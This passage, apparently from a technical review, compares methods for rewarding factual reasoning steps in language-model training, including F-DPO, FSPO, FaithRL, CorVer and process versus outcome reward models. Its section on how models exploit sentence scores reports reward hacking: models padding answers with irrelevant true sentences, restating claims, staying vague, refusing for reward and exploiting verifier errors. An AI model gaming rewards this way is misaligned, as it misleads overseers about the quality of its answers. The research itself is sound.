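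The improvement mostly disappears on AlpacaEval, where error rates were already low. TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, provides better evidence of a general effect. When Qwen2.5-14B had to pick the one true answer from a list, its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with standard DPO.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, and its factuality scores covered more than factual accuracy. It gave one response a 1 for helping with an illegal request and another a 9 for refusing the same request, so some of the measured improvement may be better refusals. Chaduvula and colleagues don't report how many of the original preferences favoured the less factual response, so their study shows that such preferences can be harmful, but not how common they are.

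### Combining imperfect verifiers

A verifier's mistakes can also put a pair in the wrong order. Ye and colleagues reduce this risk by keeping a pair of summaries only if two lightweight verifiers, a similarity measure and an entailment model, score the same one higher. Across four models and two datasets, they discarded the 27% to 37% of pairs that the verifiers ranked differently.

The two summaries in each pair are nearly identical and may differ by only a few words, because they are often the two most likely summaries the model can find for a document. This reduces differences in style and length, which DPO could learn instead of groundedness. For BART, an older summarisation model, training on such pairs raised AlignScore, a separate measure of groundedness, from 61.9 to 86.6 on news articles. Pairs of much less similar summaries raised it only to 72.0.

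Accurate labels matter more when the two summaries in a pair are similar. An earlier method assumed that a model's most likely summary was always the better one. When Ye and colleagues applied that rule to pairs of similar summaries, BART's AlignScore stayed at 62.0 in one test and fell to 36.3 in another. Filtering out disagreements usually helped, although GPT-J did slightly better without the filter on a set of Reddit posts.

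Two newer models, a small Llama model and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, gained 0.7 to 2.6 points, much less than BART. The DeepSeek model gained least. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the verifiers scored only the final summary and missed errors in the reasoning before it. In seven of eight comparisons of overall quality, ChatGPT preferred the summaries from before this training, often because they contained more detail. AlignScore and both verifiers measure whether the source text supports a summary, not whether the summary is true.

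### What a pair leaves out

Suppose a fact-checker supports nine of ten claims in one biography, eight of ten in another and one of ten in a third. The first biography has one more supported claim than the second and eight more than the third, but both pairs get the same label and start training with the same loss and weight.

When people compare two responses, they disagree more often if the responses are similar in quality. The Bradley–Terry model can use how often they disagree to estimate how much better one response is. But a rule that compares scores always picks the same response, so it ranks nine supported claims above eight every time. DPO can then keep lowering its loss by raising the preferred response's probability relative to the other's, even though the two are almost equally accurate.

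Chen and colleagues' 10-point threshold removes the pairs with the smallest gaps, but it treats a gap of 11 points the same as one of 80. F-DPO's penalty distinguishes only between factual and non-factual responses. *CPL* (2024) adds an estimate of each step's advantage to the DPO loss, because the gap between the better and worse step varies widely between pairs.

A label for a whole response also doesn't show which part made it better. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, gives this as the reason ordinary DPO may be insufficient for multi-step reasoning. When A beats B on the river question, the label doesn't record that Bucharest was the mistake. A model trained with DPO can still learn this from many pairs, but only if the false capital appears more often in rejected responses than in chosen ones. Pairs ranked by final answers alone may lack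 this pattern, since a model can answer "the Danube" after naming either capital.

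## How fact checks on each step are used in reinforcement learning

Online reinforcement learning can use more of a fact check's results than preference pairs can. A verifier scores every sentence of each new response, and the algorithm can give each sentence its own advantage. Researchers have checked these sentences against Wikipedia passages, counts of how often words occur together, and the model's other responses.

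### Changing the sign of an advantage

Li and Ng's method, FSPO (factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization), modifies GRPO in two places. It adds the average of the sentence scores (+1 for entailed, 0 for neutral and −1 for contradicted) to the answer reward:

reward = answer reward + average sentence score

GRPO turns the rewards into advantages as usual. FSPO then reverses the sign of a sentence's advantage if that sign does not match the sentence's score. A contradicted sentence in an above-average response gets a negative advantage, and an entailed sentence in a below-average response gets a positive one. Neutral sentences, including remarks such as "Wait", keep the advantage of the whole response.

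The table applies the method to the four river responses, counting both sentences of A, B and C as reasoning.

| Response | Reward | Advantage of the response | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Budapest, Danube) | 1 + 1 = 2 | +1.51 | +1.51 | +1.51 |
| B (Bucharest, Danube) | 1 + 0 = 1 | +0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| C (Budapest, Tisza) | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.90 | +0.90 | −0.90 |
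| D (unsure) | 0 + 0 = 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 | none |

Training now discourages the sentence about Bucharest and reinforces the sentence about Budapest in both responses that contain it. Outcome-based GRPO, applied to the same group of responses, reinforced the Bucharest sentence and gave the Budapest sentence no net reinforcement.

The signs of the advantages make more sense than their sizes, which still depend on how the whole response scored. C's true sentence gets +0.90, three times as much as B's true sentence about the Danube, only because C's reward was further from the group's average. B's false sentence gets a weak penalty because B's reward was closer to that average. If all four responses were copies of B, they would all get a reward of 1, every advantage would be zero, and reversing the sign would change nothing. A supported or contradicted sentence therefore gives training a direction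 only if the response's reward differs from the group's average, although Li and Ng argue that it always does, even when the answer is wrong.

FSPO also penalises D's admission of doubt exactly as much as C's false answer, so it doesn't encourage a model to abstain.

### How much FSPO helps

Li and Ng trained three models on 8,000 mathematics problems, graded only by their answers, and 2,000 questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. HHEM-2.1, an entailment model, compared each sentence with the passages supplied for the question, so a score of +1 means the passages support the sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct or truthful answers before and after training.

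| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 35.7 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 51.6 → 74.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 33.1 → 68.3 |

These gains include any that ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced without the sentence scores. Some of the improvement on HaluEval may also have come from the models learning to give their choice in the expected form, rather than from better handling of facts. All three models started below 50%, which is about what random guessing between the two options should score.

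Li and Ng compared FSPO with plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B, and FSPO scored higher on both HaluEval and MATH-500 throughout training. It also beat a version that added the average sentence score to the reward without reversing any signs, so applying each score to its own sentence seems to matter. Adding factual training data beyond 2,000 questions did not further improve results on HaluEval.

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, another team (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) later trained three models with both methods on the same data and found much smaller differences.

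| Starting model | HaluEval: GRPO | HaluEval: FSPO | TruthfulQA: GRPO | TruthfulQA: FSPO | HotpotQA: GRPO | HotpotQA: FSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.1 | 54.3 | 19.6 | 18.7 | 9.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.8 | 73.4 | 54.5 | 49.1 | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 69.8 | 68.9 | 40.3 | 41.1 | 23.8 | 25.2 |

FSPO was better in six of the nine comparisons. It was consistently ahead only on HotpotQA, the source of the factual training questions. The largest difference in the table was on TruthfulQA, where FSPO was 5.4 points behind. Most of the improvement in Li and Ng's table therefore probably came from reinforcement learning in general, with a smaller and less reliable contribution from the sentence scores.

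### Restarting from the last grounded sentence

FSPO can discourage a false sentence but doesn't show the model what to write instead. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called FaithRL, in which "faithful" means grounded. The model answers questions about a passage in its prompt, and HHEM-2.1 checks each sentence of its reasoning against that passage.

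FaithRL keeps the sentences before the first ungrounded one and has the model continue again from there. Both the original response and the new one go into the group. Since they share an opening, any difference in their rewards affects only the parts after it. The new continuation earned a higher reward than the original in 66% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. If every sentence is grounded, the model writes another response from scratch, so the total number of responses stays the same.

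The rewards depend first on the final answer:

- If the answer is wrong, every token in the response gets −1.
- If the answer is right, the answer gets +1, and each sentence of the reasoning gets +1 if it is grounded and −1 if not, minus penalties for repetition.

The algorithm subtracts the group's average token reward from each token's reward to get that token's advantage. Response B to the river question would receive −1 for Bucharest and +1 for the Danube. Response C would receive −1 for its true sentence about Budapest, whereas FSPO would reinforce that sentence. FaithRL's rule stops a model from collecting rewards for true sentences that lead to a wrong answer, but it makes some true statements lose credit.

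Nie and colleagues tested small models on five question sets with passages. The table gives average results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. F1 here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer.

| Training | Grounded answers | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.20% | 44.87 |
| GRPO | 77.29% | 38.71 |
| FSPO | 69.50% | 54.17 |
| FaithRL | 79.77% | 62.28 |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.19% | 54.31 |

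FaithRL scored highest on both F1 and groundedness, but its advantage over GRPO was much larger in F1. GRPO's lower F1 is odd because the method rewards only right answers, and it didn't occur with the two Qwen3 models in the study. Without resampling, FaithRL produced grounded answers only about one percentage point more often than the untrained model, so the sentence scores alone did little to improve groundedness. Most of the improvement depended on restarting from a grounded opening.

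The models that began with more grounded answers improved less. Qwen3-1.7B went from 90.1% to 91.5% and Qwen3-0.6B from 81.3% to 83.5%.

The change in the reasoning was clearer. On questions about news articles, a separate judge model, Qwen3-32B, checked traces that ended in a right answer for ungrounded sentences. The share of ungrounded sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5% in the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% in Qwen3-1.7B. With plain GRPO, the DeepSeek model's answers became more grounded during training, but fewer of its traces were fully grounded.

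Errors in the reasoning trace can also lead to mistakes on other questions. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions designed to trigger the mistakes that the models had made while reaching correct answers. The DeepSeek model gave grounded answers to 40.5% of these questions before training, 52.9% after GRPO and 65.5% after FaithRL.

These figures measure whether answers agree with the passage, not whether they are true. On tests of general factual accuracy, FaithRL scored higher than the untrained model but didn't get the top score. GRPO scored slightly higher on HaluEval (50.9% compared with 50.1%). On TruthfulQA, a model trained to imitate a larger one scored 41.1%, compared with 39.7% for FaithRL and 33.3% for GRPO.

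### Replacing documents with word counts

Entailment checks require evidence for every training question and a model to read it. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Math and Code*, use a cheaper signal in a method called CorVer. A small model extracts the subject and object of each sentence, and a search index counts how often their words occur near each other in Wikipedia. The count determines the sentence's reward:

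| Times the subject and object occur together | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 |
| 1 to 4 | −0.1 |
| 5 to 19 | 0 |
| 20 or more | +0.1 |

A sentence without a usable pair gets 0. The final answer gets +2 if it matches the reference and −1 if it is wrong, empty or a refusal. Correct formatting gets a smaller reward. Every token receives the rewards for the whole response plus the reward for its own sentence.

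The researchers checked 700 sentences written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to see whether the counts were related to truth. Of the sentences whose subject and object never occurred together, 24% were true. This share rose steadily with the count, reaching 81% when they occurred together at least 20 times. The signal is therefore useful on average, but it penalises some true statements and rewards some false ones.

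CorVer is good at catching invented associations. One response said Ella Fitzgerald's mother was named "Height Fitzgerald", and another gave the wrong ZIP code for Ronkonkoma, a town in New York. Both pairs had a count of zero, but GPT-4o-mini accepted both statements.

However, the count ignores how the subject and object are related. The two can be up to 1,000 tokens apart, so Wikipedia almost certainly mentions Hungary and Bucharest together at least 20 times. "Hungary's capital is Bucharest" would then earn the same +0.1 as "Hungary's capital is Budapest". A sentence can also earn the reward when details outside the pair are wrong. One sentence correctly stated that the Philadelphia Flyers had beaten the Buffalo Sabres but gave the wrong date for the deciding game, and still earned +0.1.

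Fan and colleagues compared CorVer with four other methods on five sets of factual questions, which the models answered without documents. The table shows average accuracy for the untrained models, CorVer and two of the other methods. KnowRL, a 2025 method, also rewards refusals.

| Model | Untrained | KnowRL | FSPO | CorVer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.3% | 24.8% | 33.5% | 37.7% |
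| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.7% | 36.2% | 44.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 29.3% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.4% | 30.5% | 34.6% | 37.7% |

CorVer was the most accurate in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Averaged over the two Qwen models, training took 1 hour 49 minutes with CorVer, 10 hours with FSPO and almost 16 hours with KnowRL. These times are for complete training runs with different settings, so they don't isolate the time needed to check a sentence.

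The comparison also favours CorVer's goal of answering short questions correctly from memory. The results of FSPO, the closest rival, depended heavily on its settings. With Li and Ng's main settings, it gained an average of only 0.4 percentage points over the untrained models, compared with 2.4 after Fan and colleagues adjusted those settings.

The researchers removed parts of the method for Llama-3.2-3B to find out what the sentence reward contributes. The averages below are over the same five benchmarks.

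| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| Without the sentence reward | 32.6% |
| Without the answer reward | 32.5% |
| Sentence rewards averaged over the response | 35.5% |
| Full method | 37.7% |

Each of the two rewards raised accuracy by about 2 points on its own, and the two together raised it by about 7 points. Averaging the sentence rewards over the whole response lowered accuracy by about 2 points, which agrees with Li and Ng's finding that sentence scores work better when applied to individual sentences.

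Fan and colleagues ran each version only once, however, and the results seem sensitive to small changes. One variant lowered a sentence's reward from +0.1 to −0.05 if the words for the relationship never appeared with the subject and object. This should have made the check slightly stricter, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 4.9 points. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be due to chance.

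CorVer improved the model's reasoning much less than its answers. Fan and colleagues used a version of FActScore to check the reasoning of Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions before and after training. The number of supported claims rose from 1,292 to 1,443, but the number of unsupported claims barely changed, from 251 to 255.

### Rare truths and common myths

A reward based on word counts could teach a model to avoid obscure facts. A true statement that connects two names Wikipedia never mentions together gets the same −0.2 as an invented one. The answer reward limits the damage. It gives any answer that matches the reference, however obscure, 3 points more than a wrong one, while the best sentence earns only 0.3 more than the worst.

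The results show no loss of accuracy on obscure subjects. Fan and colleagues divided the questions in PopQA, one of the five benchmarks, into four groups by how well known their subjects were. Across six models, accuracy rose by an average of 12.3 points for the best-known subjects and 7.0 points for the least known. These figures measure only the accuracy of final answers, so the models may still have learned to leave obscure facts out of their reasoning.

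Popular myths present the opposite problem, because people write about them so much. In "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the names "Sydney" and "Australia" often appear together, and even pages that correct the mistake add to the count. If a response includes this sentence in its reasoning but reaches the right final answer, CorVer rewards the sentence both for the high count and for the correct answer.

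Even so, performance on common misconceptions improved. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.2-3B scored 36.4% before training, 40.5% with answer and format rewards alone, and 46.8% with the full CorVer method. The benchmark's automatic score is crude because it compares the words of an answer with true and false reference answers. A model judge, which reads the answers for meaning, rated 55 of 100 answers truthful after CorVer, up from 44 before. The training questions came from general collections, not lists of myths, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of training with these rewards on questions that invite false answers.

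### Checking a step against the model's other responses

Hu and colleagues' own method, SSC-GRPO, uses no outside evidence. It relies on the finding that models often get facts wrong in their reasoning that they get right when asked about them separately. About 68% of the wrong answers Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave to a sample of 2,500 problems contained an error of this kind, and only 11% came from a fact the model didn't know. The analysis left out right answers, so it doesn't cover false steps like the one in response B.

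In SSC-GRPO, the model being trained judges whether each of the other responses in the group supports a step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). Each value is multiplied by 0.8 if the other response has the right answer and by 0.2 if it doesn't, and the results are added up. In the river group, A and C both contradict B's sentence about Bucharest, which gets −0.8 − 0.2 = −1. B's sentence about the Danube gets 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, because the response with the right answer supports it and the one with the wrong answer contradicts it.

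The scores have only a small effect on training because SSC-GRPO multiplies each step's advantage by a weight between 0.8 and 1.2. With Hu and colleagues' settings, B's two sentences would get weights of 0.95 and 1.05. Since B's outcome-based advantage is +1, training would still reinforce the sentence about Bucharest, with an advantage of 0.95 instead of 1. If most of the other responses named Bucharest too, the method would favour the error.

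Despite this, SSC-GRPO did slightly better than GRPO and FSPO in the same experiments. Averaged over HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, it beat GRPO by 1.3 to 1.6 points for all three models. The model's judgements of its own responses agreed with GPT-4.1's in 75% of cases for Qwen3-4B-Base and 85% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each training step took 43% to 46% longer than with GRPO. The method may be worth the extra time for facts that a model usually gets right, but it can't correct an error that the model makes consistently.

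### How models exploit sentence scores

When each sentence is scored for truth, a model can raise its reward by adding true sentences that contribute nothing. Under FSPO's formula, for example, a response with a right answer, one true sentence and one false sentence has an average sentence score of 0 and a total reward of 1. Adding eight irrelevant true sentences would raise the average to 0.8 and the reward to 1.8. Li and Ng found that FSPO's responses were about as long as GRPO's, so their models don't seem to have done this on a large scale.

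Nie and colleagues did see this during training, when a question asked which of two films, *Wild City* or *Codine*, had the director who was born earlier. The model repeatedly stated that Ringo Lam had directed the first and Henri Colpi the second, and that this "aligns with" the supplied information. It mentioned dates for both men but never compared them.

FaithRL compares each grounded sentence the model writes with the most similar earlier sentence. If the two mean nearly the same thing, the new sentence loses 0.2 from its reward. Further restatements of the same sentence lose 0.4, then 0.6, until the reward reaches zero. A second penalty applies to repeated strings of words. Removing the first penalty lowered the DeepSeek model's average F1 by 1.2 points, while removing the second lowered it by 7.6, so literal repetition was the bigger problem.

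Neither penalty would stop a model from listing new but irrelevant facts, such as the countries that border Hungary. A relevance reward like the one Chen and colleagues used can reduce such padding, but it requires another judge, and the model can also learn to exploit that judge's mistakes and biases.

**Refusals.** A model can also avoid false statements by not answering. As Fan and colleagues implemented it, KnowRL gives +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, as well as a reward for supported facts. On the answer rewards alone, a model that is right with probability *p* does better by answering only if:

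2*p* − (1 − *p*) > 1

This requires *p* to be above two-thirds. After 200 training steps, Qwen3-4B refused to answer 26,868 of 40,964 questions, or 66%. Every refusal counted as an error in the comparison with CorVer, which explains much of KnowRL's low accuracy there.

Refusing can still be the better response. Fan and colleagues report that in KnowRL's original tests, one model's refusals on SimpleQA rose from 21.3% to 37.7% while its wrong answers fell from 76.3% to 60.3%. Its right answers fell only from 2.3% to 2.0%, so nearly all the new refusals replaced wrong answers. CorVer and FaithRL prevent excessive refusals by scoring a refusal the same as a wrong answer, but this brings back the incentive to guess.

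*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method that retrieves documents and gives a single yes-or-no reward based only on whether the response contradicts them. An empty or very cautious response contradicts nothing, so a developer who uses such a reward needs another way to keep answers informative.

A model can avoid factual errors by being vague. If it doesn't know when a bridge opened, it can write that the bridge opened "in the nineteenth century" or "has a long history". The first statement is less useful than a date but easier to get right, and the second is almost impossible to disprove. FSPO gives a neutral sentence a score of 0 and leaves its advantage unchanged, so training still reinforces the sentence if the response is successful. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the share of claims that a judge considers checkable, along with the relevance of the answer. This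 should discourage "has a long history", but not necessarily "in the nineteenth century", which is checkable and true.

A more accurate verifier wouldn't solve these problems, because the score for every sentence in the examples may already be correct. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same difficulty with rubrics, lists of criteria that a response should meet. The trained model beat the original when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost to the original when similar judges compared the responses without it. Training had raised the score on the listed criteria but worsened qualities that the rubric left out, which can include factual precision, relevance and brevity.

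Models can also learn which wrong steps a verifier tends to accept. *VeriGate* shows this in mathematics by training a model to maximise the product of a PRM's step scores. On hard problems, the average PRM score reached 0.51, but a second PRM not used in training gave the same responses only 0.03, and fewer than 2% of the answers were correct.

VeriGate limits this by using the PRM only when every response in a group has a wrong answer and GRPO would otherwise have nothing to learn from. If some answers are right and others wrong, it uses ordinary outcome-based GRPO. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

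| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 24.8% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores | 10.0% |
| VeriGate's step advantages on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The results show that unreliable step scores can be worse than none, and that a trustworthy answer check can limit the harm they do. But VeriGate's rule wouldn't help with the errors that matter most for factual accuracy. The river group contains both right and wrong answers, so VeriGate would ignore the step scores and reinforce B's sentence about Bucharest. FaithRL does nearly the opposite, scoring steps only in responses with right answers. It can therefore penalise the false capital, but the model can also learn to exploit the verifier's errors in the responses that training reinforces.

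## Process against outcome feedback in tool use and knowledge questions

Steps are harder to grade outside mathematics. In tool use, a step may be a search query, which is neither true nor false, and in medicine or law, checking a step requires factual knowledge. Direct comparisons have had mixed results. A PRM was much better than an ORM at choosing among tool-use traces, but the two performed about equally across fourteen academic subjects, where an ORM that wrote out its checks did best. In one experiment with a search agent, adding rewards for good steps to a reward for the answer raised accuracy, but step rewards alone barely raised it.

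### Choosing among tool-use traces

*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 485 questions that require a model to chain several tools. One of the examples used to generate questions requires finding meat consumption and heart attack rates in every country and regressing one on the other. The model works in rounds, and in each one it writes a thought, names a tool, gives the tool an input and reads the output.

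Annotators judged each thought, tool choice and input as the model produced it. They marked a step correct if it was a reasonable action towards the final answer. Otherwise they rewrote it, and the model continued from the rewritten version. Each wrong step and its rewrite form a pair with the same history. When Nath and colleagues asked sixteen models to pick the better step in such pairs, most had particular trouble about two-thirds of the way through a trace, where the model has to turn earlier results into the next tool's input.

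Judging whether an action is reasonable is different from judging whether a statement is true. A search can be unreasonable without stating anything false, for example if it looks for the wrong year's figures, and it can be reasonable even if the page it returns is wrong.

The benchmark was too small to train reward models, so the researchers generated more data with GPT-4o in place of the annotators. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the steps, and GPT-4o judged and rewrote them. The researchers trained the PRM on 14,932 pairs of a wrong step and its rewrite, and the ORM on 11,654 pairs of an original trace and its fully corrected version. Each reward model then ranked 30 traces per benchmark question, and the table shows how often the top-ranked trace had the right answer.

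| Model that wrote the traces | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.89% | 42.65% |
| The same model after imitating corrected traces | about 49% | 60.25% |

The PRM's lead depends heavily on how the researchers turned its step scores into one score for the trace. The figures above use the highest score that any step received. On traces from the fine-tuned model, the alternatives did far worse:

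| Score given to the trace | Right answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of the step scores | 23.06% |

With any of the last three rules, the PRM would have performed much worse than the ORM. Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest and average scores penalise a trace for an early mistake even if the model recovers, and that the product favours short traces. The highest score tends to fall on a late step, which they consider a better sign of success.

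This suggests that the PRM was partly judging the outcome. Most traces contain at least one good step, so if the PRM had scored each step only on its own merits, the highest score would hardly have separated good traces from bad ones. Late in a trace, however, the PRM has the tools' output and may be able to tell whether the trace is likely to reach the right answer. Accuracy fell to 55.43% when the PRM had to score each step before seeing the result of its tool call.

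The ORM wasn't a pure case of outcome-based feedback either, because none of its labels recorded whether an answer was right. If GPT-4o had corrected any step, the original trace counted as the worse one, even if its final answer was correct. The experiment therefore compares GPT-4o's judgements of whole traces with its judgements of single steps. Lightman and colleagues made a similar comparison in mathematics with their whole-solution labels.

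The researchers also tried four ways of labelling steps and four ways of combining scores, and reported the combination that did best on the benchmark itself. This probably inflates the PRM's score relative to the ORM's, because they had more settings to choose from for the PRM. When they labelled the thought, tool choice and input separately instead of as one step, the PRM reached at most 49.48%, about the same as the ORM. They didn't use either reward model to train the model that wrote the traces, so the results concern selection only.

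### What each way of combining scores rewards

The best way to combine step scores depends on whether a single bad step should give the whole trace a low score. The table shows four rules applied to invented scores.

| Trace | Step scores | Highest | Average | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong steps and a bad one | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Four fair steps | 0.75 each | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
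| Eight good steps | 0.90 each | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Two weak steps | 0.70 each | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Using the highest step score ranks the trace with the bad step first, and the average still ranks it above the trace with four fair steps. The product ranks it last, but ranks two weak steps above eight good ones. The lowest score gives a sensible order here, although the whole result then depends on one judgement. The highest score is the least suitable rule for factual correctness, since a false statement about Hungary's capital would not lower a response's score if the next sentence scored well.

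In *SCPRM*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem using medical and legal questions that a model answers by following links in a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. The medical questions concern links between diseases and microRNAs, small molecules that regulate genes. The legal questions cover crimes and penalties in Chinese criminal law. A path through the graph can include an irrelevant symptom and still end at the right answer. Averaging the step scores lets high scores for the good steps offset a low score for the irrelevant one.

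Their reward model adds the logarithms of the step probabilities, which ranks paths in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would, so a bad step lowers the score of every path that continues from it. Because this sum penalizes longer paths, the model offsets it by adding an estimate of how closely the path matches the chain that the question requires, such as disease, gene, microRNA. They trained the model on pairs of paths, one sound and one with an error.

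The reward model based on Llama3.1-8B preferred the sound path in 95.3% of medical pairs and 88.1% of legal ones, compared with 91.8% and 86.7% for an ordinary PRM. Removing the cumulative part of the score lowered the first model's figures to 84.2% and 78.3%. The tests include no ORM, so they show that the way of combining scores matters, but not whether scoring steps works better than checking the final answer.

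### Fourteen academic subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, ran a broader comparison on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, covering fourteen subject categories including law, health, history and engineering. They trained four types of reward model. An ordinary ORM and an ordinary PRM output only scores. The other two, also an ORM and a PRM, write out a check first, as ThinkPRM does. This second ORM gives one verdict on the whole trace, while the second PRM gives a verdict on each step and stops at the first mistake.

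All four learned from traces in the same collection of 84,098 responses to 5,750 questions. Each then chose one of 16 responses to each test question. The table shows how often the chosen response had the right answer, for responses written by five models.

| Model that wrote the responses | Majority vote | ORM | PRM | ORM with written check | PRM with written check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4% | 61.1% | 60.3% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
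| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.5% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 70.1% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57.5% | 64.9% | 64.9% | 70.0% | 64.3% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 55.0% | 61.9% | 61.3% | 64.6% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 72.0% | 72.2% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 73.8% |
| Average | 59.1% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 69.2% | 65.5% |

The ordinary ORM and PRM were within a percentage point of each other for every model. Adding written checks raised the ORM's average by about 3.5 points but barely changed the PRM's. The ORM with written checks was also ahead when the researchers built the reward models on two other base models. However, it took about 0.057 seconds per response, more than a hundred times as long as the ordinary ORM.

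Lee and colleagues also tested the same reward models on MedQA (medical exam questions) and LEXam (law exam questions). The ORM and PRM that write out checks both clearly beat the ordinary ORM and PRM. The ORM with written checks beat the corresponding PRM on responses from SmolLM3-3B, and the two performed about equally on responses from gemma-2-9b-it. The researchers left out the other three models because their answers to these questions were too poor.

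All of these figures measure whether the chosen answer was right, not whether the reasoning was true. One published training example is a law question about whether a shopper has a duty to warn a stranger about a falling display case. The response correctly concludes that there is no such duty, but it also states that "Good Samaritan" laws protect people from liability for failing to help, when they actually protect people who do help. The written check describes the laws correctly but approves the answer without mentioning the response's error. The check was included in the ORM's training data because its verdict matched the answer key.

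To explain the PRMs' results, Lee and colleagues tested the reward models on ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The ORMs accepted these solutions more reliably than the PRMs did, and Lee and colleagues count this in the ORMs' favour because the answers are right. A developer who wants the steps to be true as well would count it against them. Accepting a solution is easier to justify if the model openly retracted its mistake, but the test doesn't separate such solutions from those that reached the right answer by luck.

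The ORMs take some account of the reasoning and haven't simply memorised which answers are right. When the researchers replaced the steps before the final one with steps from other solutions, the ORMs' performance on this group dropped sharply.

### Why long traces are harder for a PRM

A verifier that checks every step has more chances to make a mistake in a longer trace. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, independently, and passes a trace only if it accepts every step. A flawless trace of *T* steps then passes with probability 0.95^*T*. The table also shows the effect of a 1% error rate.

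| Steps in a flawless trace | Passes if 5% of good steps are rejected | Passes if 1% are rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

The harm is greatest when the traces being compared differ in length. If the first verifier also accepts half of all wrong steps, a five-step trace with one false step passes 0.95⁴ × 0.5 = 41% of the time, more often than the flawless 20-step trace. When two traces are the same length and one has a single false step, the flawless one is 1.9 times as likely to pass, however long they are.

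Lee and colleagues prove a related result. They treat the probability that a whole trace is correct as the product of the probabilities for its steps, and a PRM estimates each of these. In logarithms, the errors in the estimates add up. The expected squared error for the whole trace is then at least:

(σ² − 2*k*ρ) × *T*

Here σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the step errors. Errors more than *k* steps apart are uncorrelated, and ρ limits how strongly nearby errors can cancel out. If σ² is 0.04, *k* is 1 and ρ is 0.01, the minimum variance of the summed error is 0.1 for a five-step trace and 0.4 for a 20-step one. The minimum is higher for a PRM that writes out its checks, because sampling the text adds random variation at every step.

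The theorem's limit on an ORM's error doesn't grow with length, but the theorem assumes that the variance of this error stays below a fixed value at any length, so much of the contrast comes from the assumptions. A real ORM may also be less accurate on long traces. The theorem concerns products of step scores, whereas the main experiments used the lowest step score. The theorem also assumes that if the final step is right, every earlier step was right, which excludes the solutions with trace errors that Lee and colleagues use to explain the PRMs' weakness.

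Their measurements support the idea more strongly for the PRM with written checks than for the ordinary PRM. Both PRMs got worse at judging traces as the number of steps rose, and they declined considerably more than the ORMs. But across the fourteen subjects, the correlation between average trace length and the improvement over a majority vote was −0.61 for the PRM with written checks and only −0.06 for the ordinary PRM. Length therefore explains little of how the ordinary PRM's improvement varied between subjects.

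The rule for combining scores doesn't explain them either. On responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ordinary PRM chose the right answer 64.9% of the time using the lowest step score or the product of the scores, 64.2% using the last step's score and 63.6% using the average. These differences are far smaller than those in the tool-use experiment, where using the highest score worked best. Lee and colleagues didn't report results for that rule.

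### How good the step labels were

The ORM had better labels than the PRM outside mathematics. An answer key shows with certainty whether a response picked the right option, but labeling steps in law or medicine requires an expert or a substitute for one. In Lee and colleagues' data, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct labeled the steps. It was given the correct answer but no documents, so it had to judge factual claims from memory.

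In mathematics, the PRM learned from the human step labels in PRM800K and beat the ordinary ORM. The researchers also derived the ORM's labels from these step labels, counting a solution as correct only if every step was. Both kinds of label came from different sources in the other subjects, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the subject from the effects of the label sources.

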